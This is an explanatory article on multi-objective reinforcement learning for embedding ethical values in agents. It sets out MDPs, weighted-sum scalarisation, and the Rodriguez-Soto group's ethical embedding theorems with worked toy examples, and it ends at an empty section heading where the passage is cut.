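# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for embedding ethical values in agents

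## Reinforcement learning with several rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Anything the designer leaves out of the rewards does not affect what the agent learns. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe an agent that robs a pharmacy because its reward does not penalise robbery, and another that passes an injured person because its reward covers only travel time.

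Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with several. This appeals to researchers in machine ethics, who try to make automated systems act acceptably, because a designer can write one reward for the agent's task and another for acting ethically, then decide separately how much each should count. Designers often combine the rewards in a weighted sum. If the weight on the ethical reward is too small, the agent gets a higher total by ignoring that reward. Since 2021, a group at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) and the University of Barcelona has studied when a large enough weight exists and how to compute it.

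### Markov decision processes

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard model of an agent acting over time, the Markov decision process (MDP). A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a delivery robot, this is where it is, where the pedestrians are and what it is carrying. In each state, the agent has a set of possible actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The process is called "Markov" because those probabilities don't also depend on earlier history. A reward function assigns a number to each step.

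A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour. It gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action, and it is deterministic if one action always has probability 1. To compare policies one needs a measure of how well each does in the long run, and here the discount factor comes in, a number γ of at least 0 and less than 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after a delay of ten steps counts for about 3.5. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards that the policy collects from a state s onwards:

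V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of successive steps and E is the average over chance. The sum inside the brackets is the return. "Value" has no moral meaning in this usage. A moral value, such as civility, is a principle about how to act, and the two senses sit awkwardly close together in this literature.

With one reward, at least one deterministic policy is optimal, meaning that it does at least as well as every other policy in every state. Most learning methods find an optimal policy using the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Q-learning, a standard example, estimates the value of each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step, without needing the transition probabilities. The Bellman equation holds only because the return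 is a sum, which becomes important when there is a second reward.

### Two returns and no single best policy

A multi-objective MDP is an ordinary MDP except that each step yields a list of rewards, one per objective, so the value of a policy is also a list. One policy may do better than another on one objective and worse on a second, and the model alone provides no way to rank the two policies.

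Suppose a delivery robot has an individual reward for deliveries, an ethical reward for consideration towards pedestrians, and only five possible policies. The numbers below are invented. The last three columns give each policy's score, which is its individual return plus w times its ethical return.

| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
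| A: never gives way | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: gives way at crossings | 5 | 4 | 7 | 8.2 | 13 |
| C: gives way everywhere | 2 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 22 |
| D: gives way at crossings, longer route | 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 10 |
| E: gives way everywhere, longer route | 1 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 21 |

Someone who cares about both returns has no reason to choose D, because B is better on both. They also have no reason to choose E, because C has the same ethical return and more deliveries. One policy Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front, which here consists of A, B and C.

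Someone must then decide how the objectives trade off. A scalarisation function expresses that decision by turning the list of returns into one number. The simplest kind is linear scalarisation, which is a weighted sum. If the individual return has weight 1 and the ethical return has weight w, A scores 10, B scores 5 + 4w and C scores 2 + 10w. A scores highest when w is below 0.8, and C scores highest when w is above 0.8. B never scores highest, because it beats A only when w is above 1.25 and beats C only when w is below 0.5. The policies that are optimal for at least one weighted sum form the convex hull, which in this example contains A and C. B is excluded because it lies below the straight line from A to C on a graph with the two returns as axes.

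Combining rewards into a weighted sum can rule out the option a user prefers. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that can dig at either of two sites with one mineral each, or at a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it keeps two sets of clients at least partly satisfied, but no pair of mineral prices would make it the most profitable. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give a similar example of a self-driving car that balances speed against comfort.

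If the robot tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and C for the day, its average returns are 6 and 5, both higher than B's. B is therefore Pareto-optimal only if such mixtures are excluded. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that when they are allowed, the Pareto front and the convex hull often contain infinitely many policies. The averages also hide the fact that this robot gives way to nobody on half of its days. Deschamps and colleagues warn that random policies may be ethically questionable where people need firm guarantees, such as in medical treatment.

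A lexicographic ordering avoids trade-offs by using a lower objective only to choose between policies that tie on every higher one. With the ethical return first, C and E tie at 10, and C ranks higher because it makes one more delivery. B would rank below them however many deliveries it made, because its ethical return is only 4. With the individual return first, the choice would be A. The ordering that puts the ethical return first picks the same policy as every weighted sum with w above 0.8.

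### Why designers like weighted sums

The main attraction of a weighted sum is that it lets the designer use any single-reward method. The weighted sum of the returns equals the return of the weighted sum of rewards, so the designer can combine the rewards in advance and give the learner an ordinary MDP with one reward per step.

Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a speed bump, whose user has put weights of 0.1 on speed, 0.5 on saving money and 0.4 on comfort. Braking yields rewards of −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1, but the learner receives only their weighted sum, which is 1. Accelerating yields 5, −0.2 and −1, for which the learner receives 0.

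Other scalarisation functions cannot be split into steps like this. Deschamps and colleagues also imagine a truck that serves two clients for a company that must not neglect either, so the score is the smaller of the two delivery totals. Each delivery helps only one client, so scored on its own it earns the smaller of 1 and 0, which is 0. Yet five deliveries to each client earn a total score of 5. Because the total score is no longer the sum of the scores at each step, the Bellman equation no longer holds. The best policy may now have to keep count of past deliveries or to randomise, and neither is ever necessary for an optimal policy with a single summed reward.

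Keeping rewards separate during learning can be useful even if they will eventually be summed. Roijers and colleagues discuss Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as the maximisation of a single summed reward. They reply that converting several rewards into one is often impossible, impractical or undesirable when learning has to happen. The weights may not be known yet, as when a transport system must trade travel time against pollution credits whose price changes daily. The people in charge may also be unable to state the weights, because most people find it easier to choose between actual options than to put a number on a hypothetical trade-off, which is even harder for a committee. Separate rewards let an algorithm first compute the convex hull, and with it the range of weights for which each policy is best.

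### From hand-tuned bonuses to a computed weight

Early work on ethical rewards mostly summed the rewards without any such analysis. In ethics shaping, Wu and Lin took the ethical signal from records of ordinary human behaviour, assuming that most of it is ethical, because they thought it hopeless to write rewards by hand for every ethical situation. The records need not concern the agent's task. The method uses them to estimate how likely a person is to take each action in each state, and compares these probabilities with the agent's own. The agent receives a penalty for an action that it favours but people almost never take, and a bonus for one that it neglects but people nearly always take. Both grow with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and each has a scale factor that the designer sets.

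In one of Wu and Lin's experiments, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk. It earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses a point on every step before that. Sixteen babies are in the room, five of them crying. The task reward does not depend on the babies, and 48,620 routes reach the milk in the minimum of 18 steps. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comforted more of the crying ones than the simulated humans in its data did, with little loss of learning speed. Wu and Lin generated that data from random walks programmed to follow two rules about babies 95% of the time, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover clean rules from data that contain them. They also tuned the scale factors and report results for the best-performing settings. A designer with a new task would have to tune them again, and no theorem establishes when the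 bonus is large enough.

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued that treating each aspect of alignment as a separate objective may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to obtain with a single reward. They also objected to linear weights, because the agent's behaviour then depends heavily on the relative scale of the rewards. For example, with w = 1 the robot in the table follows C, which scores 12 against 10 for A. If each delivery earned ten points instead of one, A would score 100 and C would score 30, so the robot would stop giving way to pedestrians even though nobody had decided that pedestrians matter less.

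Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, write that a linear sum is simple to implement but may fail to capture the intended behaviour, and that researchers often use non-linear functions instead. These alternatives, which include lexicographic methods, lose some of the convenience described above.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), the Barcelona group (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar) answered the objection about scale while keeping the weighted sum. They agreed that relative scale is a serious problem, especially when the agent must meet the ethical objective in full, such as when a robot sent to buy something must never steal it, however much time that would save. But they attributed the problem to choosing the weight without looking at the actual rewards. If the weight is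 calculated from those rewards, a change of scale only changes the result. In the example with ten points per delivery, the threshold moves from 0.8 to 8.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues divide the work into two steps. Reward specification turns ethical knowledge into rewards, with penalties for breaking norms and bonuses for praiseworthy acts, and combines these with the individual reward in a multi-objective MDP. Ethical embedding then converts this into an ordinary MDP by multiplying the ethical reward by a computed weight and adding it to the individual reward. The aim is for every optimal policy of the resulting MDP to be ethical and to earn as much individual reward as an ethical policy can. They prove that a suitable weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy exists. They therefore end with a single reward, much as in Sutton's hypothesis, but they need the separate rewards to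 determine it. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend the approach to several moral values at once.

All of this happens before the agent starts to learn. The designer changes only the rewards that the environment gives. No filter blocks forbidden actions, and the learning algorithm needs no ethical component; plain Q-learning was enough in the 2021 experiment. However, the guarantee covers only optimal policies. A learner that stops short of the optimum may still behave badly, and while exploring it can break any norm and receive only a penalty.

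## Turning a moral value into reward functions

Wu and Lin estimated the ethical reward from records of human behaviour. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, object that an agent trained this way picks up people's habits, which may not be ethical. The agent also has no explicit statement of the norms it must never break, such as the norm against stealing. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead use fixed rules to derive the ethical reward from a written definition of a single moral value.

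Following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, they distinguish the ethical problem of choosing a moral theory from the technical problem of building that theory into an agent, and they concentrate on the technical one. They still want a format that suits duty ethics, consequentialism and virtue ethics, because they regard the three as complementary.

### Norms and action scores

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, following the philosopher David Heyd, write that older moral theories sorted actions into three groups: obligatory because they are good, prohibited because they are bad, and permitted because they are neither. In the twentieth century, philosophers such as J. O. Urmson discussed a fourth group, called supererogatory actions, which are good but not a duty, such as acts of charity. A list of norms cannot distinguish these from merely permitted actions, because it neither requires nor forbids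 giving to charity or tying a shoelace. A second measure has to record how praiseworthy each action is.

A moral value consists of a finite set of norms and an action score. Each norm prohibits, permits or obliges one action. The score ranges from −1 for an action that strongly demotes the value to 1 for an action that strongly promotes it. The norms and scores must be consistent, so a prohibited action must have a negative score and an obligatory action must have a score of zero or higher. A designer therefore cannot prohibit and oblige the same action, since no score could satisfy both rules.

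Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) introduced the pair in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, a paper about several agents learning together. They called it the "signature" of a moral value because they did not claim to capture all the complexity of moral values. In that version, each norm had its own penalty and a condition stating when it applied, and the score depended on the circumstances as well as the action. In the simpler 2022 version, every norm has the same penalty, and circumstances enter only through how the designer defines the actions and the states in which each one is available. The authors themselves stress that circumstances matter, giving the example of abortion with the woman's consent, which many Western European countries do not regard as blameworthy and some other countries prohibit.

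Their running example is the public civility game. An agent heading to a destination finds rubbish blocking its path, with another agent nearby. It can throw the rubbish at the other agent, push it aside where it hits nobody, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. Civility here consists of one norm, which prohibits hitting the other agent with the rubbish, and two scores, −1 for hitting the agent and 1 for using the bin. Pushing the rubbish aside is permitted, and Rodríguez Soto's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (2023), describes it as neutral.

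### The normative and evaluative rewards

The norms become rewards through a penalty function. For a norm n, a state s and an action a that the agent takes in s, the penalty is:

P(s, a) = −1 if n prohibits a, or if n obliges a different action that is available in s

P(s, a) = 0 otherwise

The normative reward RN(s, a) is the sum of these penalties over all norms, so an action that breaks two norms has a normative reward of −2. A permission has no effect on the rewards. An obligation produces a penalty at every step where the agent could do the required action but does something else. If a norm obliges a robot to greet people, the designer has to make "greet" available only when a greeting is due, or the robot will lose a point whenever it does anything else.

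The evaluative reward keeps only the positive part of the action score E:

RE(s, a) = max(0, E(a))

An action that is blameworthy but permitted thus earns 0, the same as a neutral one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose this to avoid restricting the agent's choices further. Negative scores therefore don't affect training and are used only in the consistency rule. An agent that hits someone loses a point because of the norm, not because of the action's negative score. In practice, the designer needs to score only the actions they consider praiseworthy.

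The ethical reward is RN + RE. The two parts have equal weight because the authors take the ethics literature to treat the two dimensions as equally important. For the civility game this gives:

| What the agent does with the rubbish | Action score | RN | RE | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws it at the other agent | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Pushes it aside, hitting nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
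| Takes it to the bin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the 2020 simulations, in which both agents were learning, an agent was hurt in 63% of episodes when there were no ethical rewards. When Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues added only the penalty, nobody was hurt, but the rubbish reached a bin in only 45% of episodes. When they also added the evaluative reward, the rubbish reached a bin in every episode.

### What counts as an ethical policy

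Let V0, VN and VE be the value functions for the individual, normative and evaluative rewards. In the 2022 paper, a policy is ethical if it meets two conditions:

VN = 0

VE = the highest VE that any policy can reach

An ethical-optimal policy is one with the highest V0, the value for the individual reward, among the ethical policies. In the civility game, an agent following such a policy takes the rubbish to the bin and otherwise reaches its destination as fast as it can.

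A policy meets the first condition, an expected normative return of exactly zero, only if it never breaks a norm. This holds even though the return is an average, because RN is never positive and so nothing can cancel a penalty. Any chance of breaking a norm, however small or far in the future, makes the expected sum of penalties negative.

That argument does not apply to the evaluative return, where uneven behaviour can have the same average as consistent behaviour, as with the robot that tossed a coin each morning. If the highest possible average evaluative return is 1, ignoring discounting, a robot that helps two pedestrians on half of its trips and nobody on the others counts as just as praiseworthy as one that helps one pedestrian on every trip.

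In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had defined the first condition differently, as reaching the highest normative return that any policy can achieve, whether or not it is zero. The two definitions agree whenever some policy breaks no norm, because the maximum is then zero. They differ when a violation is unavoidable. Suppose a delivery robot has to leave its depot, but can only do so by driving over a flower bed or blocking a wheelchair ramp, and norms prohibit both. No policy has a normative return of zero, so no policy is ethical under the 2022 definition. Under the 2021 definition, a policy that breaks only one of the norms, and only once, can still be ethical.

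Under the more generous 2021 definition, discounting affects which violations count as least bad when the maximum normative return is below zero. With γ = 0.9, delaying a violation by ten steps reduces its penalty from 1 to about 0.35. If the robot can wait in its depot for ten steps before it has to choose, the policy that waits has the higher normative return. The definition therefore excludes the policy that leaves at once, even though waiting does not reduce the harm to the flower bed or the wheelchair user.

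### The existence condition and the soundness theorem

All the results assume that at least one ethical policy exists, a condition the authors call ethical policy existence. They compare it to the philosophical principle that "ought implies can", which holds that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do. The assumption fails most simply in an environment with a single state and a single action that breaks a norm, an example given in the 2020 paper.

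Given this condition, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that their specification is sound. Every policy that is optimal for the ethical reward RN + RE is an ethical policy. The proof is short and shows exactly where the condition comes in:

1. Let N be the highest normative return that any policy can reach and M the highest evaluative return. No policy can have a sum VN + VE above N + M.
2. By the existence condition, some policy reaches N and M at once. The highest possible sum is therefore exactly N + M.
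3. An optimal policy for the ethical reward must have this sum. Since its normative return cannot exceed N and its evaluative return cannot exceed M, it must reach both.

Under the 2022 definition, the condition also makes N equal to zero, so the optimal policy breaks no norm.

The proof does not include the individual reward, so the theorem applies only to an agent that maximizes the ethical reward alone. A further argument has to show that the result still holds when the agent also has a task. The theorem establishes that the rewards faithfully express the norms and scores, but not that those norms and scores are good, so an agent can perfectly follow a badly written norm.

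The same reasoning works for any positive weights on RN and RE. A policy that reaches both maxima is best whether a penalty counts the same as a praiseworthy act or a hundred times as much. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who began in 2021 with a separate weight for each of the three rewards, could therefore set the normative and evaluative weights equal without losing generality. This step is valid only when the existence condition holds.

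### When praiseworthy acts pay for a violation

In the 2021 paper, the two ethical rewards are meant to keep an agent from learning to perform as many praiseworthy acts as possible while disregarding some of the norms. With a single score for good and bad acts, enough good deeds could make up for a prohibited one.

Yet the learner receives the sum of the two rewards, and a sum allows exactly this kind of compensation. Suppose a delivery robot can reach three people who need help only by crossing a private garden, and a norm prohibits crossing it. Helping each person has a score of 1. Without discounting, the returns are:

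| Policy | Normative return | Evaluative return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out of the garden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crosses the garden and helps all three | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The highest normative return is 0 and the highest evaluative return is 3, but no policy reaches both, so there is no ethical policy under either definition. The theorem therefore does not apply, and an agent trained on the ethical reward will cross the garden because the return for crossing is 2, which is more than 0.

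A larger ethical weight multiplies both sums, so it puts the policy that breaks the norm further ahead. A larger weight on the normative reward alone would help. If a penalty counted more than three times as much as a praiseworthy act, the robot would stay out. With equal weights, then, only the existence condition protects the norms.

The outcome can also depend on the discount factor γ, which designers rarely choose with ethical trade-offs in mind. If the robot enters the garden on its first step and helps one person on each of the next three, then with γ = 0.9 the discounted sum is −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 1.44, and crossing is still better. With γ = 0.5 the sum is −0.125, and the robot stays out.

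It may well be right for the robot to cross the garden, particularly if the three people are in danger, but then the designer should write that exception into the norm. The definition of a moral value treats norms as minimum requirements, and good deeds do not justify breaking them. When the condition fails, the rewards do not preserve this difference between norms and good deeds.

The separate rewards at least let the designer detect the problem. The proof suggests a test that involves solving three ordinary MDPs, with RN, RE and their sum as the rewards. If the maximum return for the sum equals the other two maxima added together, some policy reaches both. In the garden, the maximum for the sum is 2 and the other two add up to 3, so no policy reaches both. For the 2022 definition, the designer must also check that the maximum normative return is zero. Someone who had only the combined ethical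 reward would see a maximum return of 2 and have no reason to suspect a violation.

This problem arises because the evaluative condition compares a policy with all policies, including those that break norms. The condition could instead require the highest evaluative return among policies that never break a norm. An ethical policy would then exist whenever some policy obeys the norms, and in the example it would be the one that stays out of the garden. However, RN + RE with equal weights would no longer specify this policy correctly, because the agent would still prefer to cross the garden. The designer would need to compute a weight for the norms as well, or use an ordering that considers them first.

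### Acts beyond the call of duty

The action score exists because some good acts are not duties. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues cite Heyd's view that higher ideals can only be recommended, not strictly required. But their definition of an ethical policy requires the highest evaluative return that any policy can reach, so an agent that breaks no norm and does much good, but less than it could, is not ethical. The 2021 paper calls every such policy "unethical" for simplicity.

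This can be very demanding. Suppose a delivery robot has three policies that break no norm. It can help nobody and make ten deliveries, help one person and make four, or help two people and make none. Only the last is ethical. The individual return doesn't affect which policy counts as ethical, so the robot must give up all of its deliveries to help a second person, even though, by the paper's own account, it has no duty to do so.

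The authors reply, among other things, that they count an agent that performs supererogatory acts as aligned with the moral value, following Gabriel and the philosopher Margit Sutrop. This supports calling the most generous robot ethical, but it gives no reason to call the others unethical. The authors also consider treating the acts simply as permitted, but decline because they do not want to stretch the meaning of a permission. Treating them as permitted would have made no difference to the agent, since permissions do not affect the rewards.

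In their main reply, a footnote, they acknowledge that the definition may seem too restrictive and ask readers to see it as a requirement for the theoretical guarantees. They compare it to game theory, where the most important theorems assume that every rational agent maximises its utility. The comparison is a little awkward, because game theorists use that assumption to predict what agents will do, while this definition sets the standard for what an agent should do.

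They are largely right on the technical point, though. If a policy counted as ethical whenever it broke no norm and helped at least one person, the best ethical policy would be the one with four deliveries. With an ethical weight of w, the three policies score 10, 4 + w and 2w. The middle one, like the policy of giving way only at crossings in the first example, lies outside the convex hull, so no weight makes it optimal. A large weight would still produce a policy that is ethical in this relaxed sense, but the robot would make no deliveries when it could have made four. The strict definition allows a weighted sum to produce an ethical policy with the highest possible individual return in every case.

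How much this matters depends on the agent. Critics often object that moral theories requiring people to do all the good they can leave them no room for lives of their own. A delivery robot has no life of its own to protect, but missed deliveries still affect its owner and customers. The designer can limit missed deliveries by scoring only a few acts as praiseworthy, but acts without a positive score bring no ethical reward. The rewards therefore cannot represent an act that the agent should do when it interferes little with deliveries but may skip when it interferes a lot.

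### Moral dilemmas

The consistency rule allows genuine moral dilemmas, in which an agent has two duties and cannot fulfil both. Two norms may oblige different actions available in the same state, and both actions may have positive scores. Whichever action the agent chooses, it breaks the other norm and loses a point.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that the norms of a moral value never contradict each other, which leaves out moral dilemmas. They justify this by arguing, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell does in *Human Compatible*, that a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so an artificial agent cannot do more harm than a human would, even if it decides wrongly.

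The argument is plausible when the options are balanced, but in many conflicts between duties they are not. If a robot had to break a promise about a delivery time to avoid injuring someone, few people would find the choice difficult. In the 2022 version, though, both violations carry a penalty of 1, so the two options get the same normative reward. The 2020 version could distinguish them because each norm has its own penalty.

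In the example of the flower bed and the wheelchair ramp, suppose that the robot must break one of the norms immediately and that no praiseworthy acts are at stake. The two choices tie on normative return, and both are ethical under the 2021 definition. An ethical-optimal policy then picks whichever one earns more individual reward. If blocking the ramp saves time, the robot will always block it. Russell's argument concerns the harm in a single decision, and always settling dilemmas in favour of the delivery company is harder to defend.

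That example also shows that consistent norms are not enough. In most streets, a robot can easily respect the prohibitions on damaging flower beds and on blocked ramps, but the layout of one depot brings them into conflict. To find this conflict, a designer has to check the norms against the environment, as the existence condition does, and not just against each other. Under the 2022 definition, one unavoidable violation makes the theorem inapplicable to the whole task, even the parts where no dilemma arises. The 2021 definition is less strict, since its guarantee still holds if some policy keeps the penalties to a minimum and is also as praiseworthy as possible.

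In the title of their 2020 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use "sequential moral dilemmas" to mean situations where agents that pursue only their own interests can settle into unethical behaviour, although ethical policies are available to them. Changing the rewards can resolve this conflict between self-interest and ethics, but a conflict between two duties requires deciding which one comes first. In 2022, they suggested that a ranking of moral values, fixed in advance, could settle this for norms that belong to different values.

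## Why a large enough weight makes ethical behaviour optimal

The soundness theorem leaves out the individual reward, which can make breaking a norm more rewarding overall than following it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore need a second theorem, which shows that the designer can scale up the ethical reward enough to prevent this.

### The embedding problem

The agent learns in an ordinary MDP whose reward combines the two:

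R(s, a) = R0(s, a) + w × [RN(s, a) + RE(s, a)]

The ethical embedding problem, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues posed it in 2021, is to find a positive ethical weight w for which every optimal policy of this MDP is ethical-optimal. Every optimal policy must qualify because a learning algorithm may find any one of them. In the opening example with five policies, a weight of exactly 0.8 makes both policy A, which never gives way, and policy C, which gives way everywhere, optimal. C is ethical-optimal, but the robot could learn A instead, so only weights above 0.8 solve the problem.

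*Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper of the same year by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, gives the fullest version of the existence proof. It also requires the smallest suitable weight, so that the designer interferes as little as possible with the agent's learning.

### The proof

Let G = VN + VE be the ethical return of a policy, and let V0* and G* be the individual and ethical returns of an ethical-optimal policy. We assume an ethical policy exists. The proof is as follows, with some details filled in.

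1. A deterministic stationary policy picks one action for each state and keeps to it. With n states and at most k actions in each, there are at most kⁿ such policies. Ten states and four actions give 1,048,576, which is a large number but a finite one. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy of this kind.
2. By the soundness theorem, a policy is ethical exactly when its ethical return is the highest possible from every state. An unethical rival therefore falls short in at least one state s. The shortfall G*(s) − G(s) is its ethical gap there, and it is positive.
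3. From state s, the ethical-optimal policy scores higher than the rival if V0*(s) + wG*(s) > V0(s) + wG(s). Rearranged, this becomes w > [V0(s) − V0*(s)] / [G*(s) − G(s)]. An optimal policy has to be best from every state, so a weight above this ratio rules the rival out.
4. Calculate the ratio for every unethical rival and every state in which it has an ethical gap. A finite list has a largest entry, and any positive weight above it rules out all the rivals together.
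5. Some deterministic policy is still optimal, and it must be ethical. All ethical policies have the same ethical return, so the weighted term adds the same amount to each, and the individual return decides between them. Only ethical-optimal policies remain.

The argument also holds for policies that randomise. Such a policy is optimal only if every action it might take is optimal, so it can only mix actions that belong to ethical-optimal behaviour.

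The ratio in step 3 is the individual return that the rival gains by being unethical, divided by the ethical return that it gives up. If the rival gains nothing, any positive weight rules it out. Once the weight is high enough to rule out a rival, any higher weight does too, because each increase adds more to the score of the ethical-optimal policy than to the rival's. The largest ratio is also the exact threshold if the guarantee has to hold from every state, since at that weight some rival scores at least as well as the ethical-optimal policy.

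For the delivery robot, the ratios against C are 8/10 = 0.8 for A, 3/6 = 0.5 for B and 2/7 ≈ 0.29 for D. The largest is the 0.8 found earlier.

The same calculation reproduces a published threshold for the 2021 version of the public civility game, in which an agent loses ten points for hitting the other agent and gains ten for using the bin. The ethical policy has an individual return of 0.59 and an ethical return of 2.4.

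| Rival policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Individual gain | Ethical gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 4.08 | 12.4 | 0.33 |
| Pushes the rubbish aside | 2.27 | 0 | 1.68 | 2.4 | 0.70 |

The rival that hurts nobody determines the weight. Throwing the rubbish at someone saves more time, but it loses so much ethical return that a weight of 0.33 is enough to deter it. Small lapses that save a lot of time require larger weights. Halving a lapse does not necessarily reduce the weight required. In the workshop version, the rival on the second row has returns of 1.43 and 1.2, halfway between those for pushing the rubbish aside and binning it, and the threshold is still 0.7.

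### The line-crossing version

The main 2021 paper only sketches this proof, in two steps. First, if an unethical policy is optimal at some weight, a larger weight makes it worse than an ethical policy. Second, the designer finds the unethical policy that needs the greatest increase and raises the weight by that much.

In 2022, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gave a more geometrical argument. They let the two weights add up to 1, with u on the ethical return and 1 − u on the individual return. The lead of the ethical-optimal policy over a rival is then:

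f(u) = (1 − u)(V0* − V0) + u(G* − G)

If a rival has the higher individual return, f is negative at u = 0, where only that return counts, and positive at u = 1, where only the ethical return counts. Since f is continuous, Bolzano's theorem implies that it is zero somewhere in between. Because f is a straight line, it stays positive from that crossing up to u = 1. The threshold is the largest value of u at which this crossing occurs for any rival.

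Solving f(u) = 0 shows that the two arguments give the same number, since u/(1 − u) equals the ratio in step 3. For policy A, the crossing is at u = 8/18, and 8/18 divided by 10/18 is 0.8. The geometric version also shows why the individual reward has to keep some weight. At u = 1, policies C and E tie, so the robot could take the longer route for no reason.

The 2022 proof is less rigorous in two places. It uses the rival with the last crossing without explaining why a last crossing exists, though the theorem's restriction to finite MDPs guarantees one. It also treats each return as a single number, whereas the workshop proof specifies the state in which the rival falls short.

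The 2022 proof directly establishes that the ethical-optimal returns lie on the convex hull. They lie at one end of it because no policy has a higher ethical return.

### The existence condition and full observation

Without the existence condition, a large enough weight still gives the highest possible sum of normative and evaluative returns, but the policy that reaches it may break a norm, as in the garden example.

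Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a single ethical reward. An automated theorem prover decides whether an action breaks a system of norms, and the agent receives a fixed penalty if it does, but no reward for praiseworthy acts. Neufeld defines an ethical policy as one that maximises the return from these penalties, and restates the existence theorem for this case. Every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for a single reward, so the condition that an ethical policy exists is always met, although that policy may still break norms where violations are unavoidable. Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are ethical. It does affect the weight needed, because halving the penalty halves every ethical gap and doubles the threshold.

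The proof also assumes that the agent can see the state. For example, a robot approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting one time in ten. It loses 1 point of individual reward if it stops, and 1 point of ethical reward if it drives past a waiting pedestrian. If the robot can see the pedestrian, any ethical weight above 1 makes it stop for them. If a parked van blocks its view, it can only stop every time or never. Never stopping saves 1 point of individual reward per approach and loses an average of 0.1 points of ethical reward, so the weight must now exceed 10. A designer who calculated the weight from a complete model of the street might choose 2, and the robot would then never stop.

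### A learner that stops short of the optimum

The theorem describes optimal policies but doesn't show that the agent will find one. For that, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rely on the result that plain Q-learning in a finite MDP reaches an optimal policy with enough training if the agent keeps trying random actions now and then. In their civility game, the agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and its returns settled at those of the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500.

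*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) puts the requirement a little more loosely, promising ethical-optimal behaviour once the learned policy approximates the optimal one well enough. How well that is depends on the weight. Let w₀ be the threshold, and suppose that the learned policy scores at most ε below the optimum. Then:

ethical gap ≤ ε / (w − w₀)

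At the threshold weight w₀, the ethical-optimal policy scores at least as well as any other, so w₀ times the ethical gap is enough to cancel any gain in individual return from the learned policy. The remaining weight times the ethical gap is a net loss, which cannot exceed ε.

The 2021 papers set the weight at 0.71, just above the threshold of 0.7. The smallest sufficient weight interferes least with the task, but it also leaves the least room for error. At 0.71, the ethical policy scores 2.294 and pushing the rubbish aside scores 2.27, so an error of about 1% in the estimated scores is enough for the agent to learn the wrong policy. A weight of 1.7 would widen the gap between the two scores from 0.024 to 2.4.

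Even then, the bound applies to an average. A slight lapse in every episode can produce the same gap as a serious lapse in a few. Average returns and violations therefore cannot show whether an agent meets a standard set for individual episodes. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) treats this limitation as decisive for interpreting results.

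*ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that makes an optimal policy minimise the chance of reaching an unsafe state, and warns that penalties larger than this may lengthen training. So in practice a designer wants a weight somewhat above the threshold, but not far above it.

Neufeld's experiment with a small version of Pac-Man shows that a trained agent can fall short of the optimal policy. In this version, eating a ghost earns 200 points but breaks a norm. After 9,000 training games, an agent trained with a weighted sum ate an average of 0.142 ghosts per game over 1,000 test games, compared with 0.851 for an agent with no ethical reward. When Neufeld added a filter that blocked forbidden actions during the test games, the weighted-sum agent's average fell to 0.001, and it won 86.3% of games instead of 82.0%. Because the filtered policy did better on both measures, the unfiltered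 policy was almost certainly not optimal at any positive weight. A second agent, which put the norms first without using a weight, had exactly the same results. Both findings suggest that the agent's learning was incomplete rather than that the weight was too small.

### Why finiteness matters

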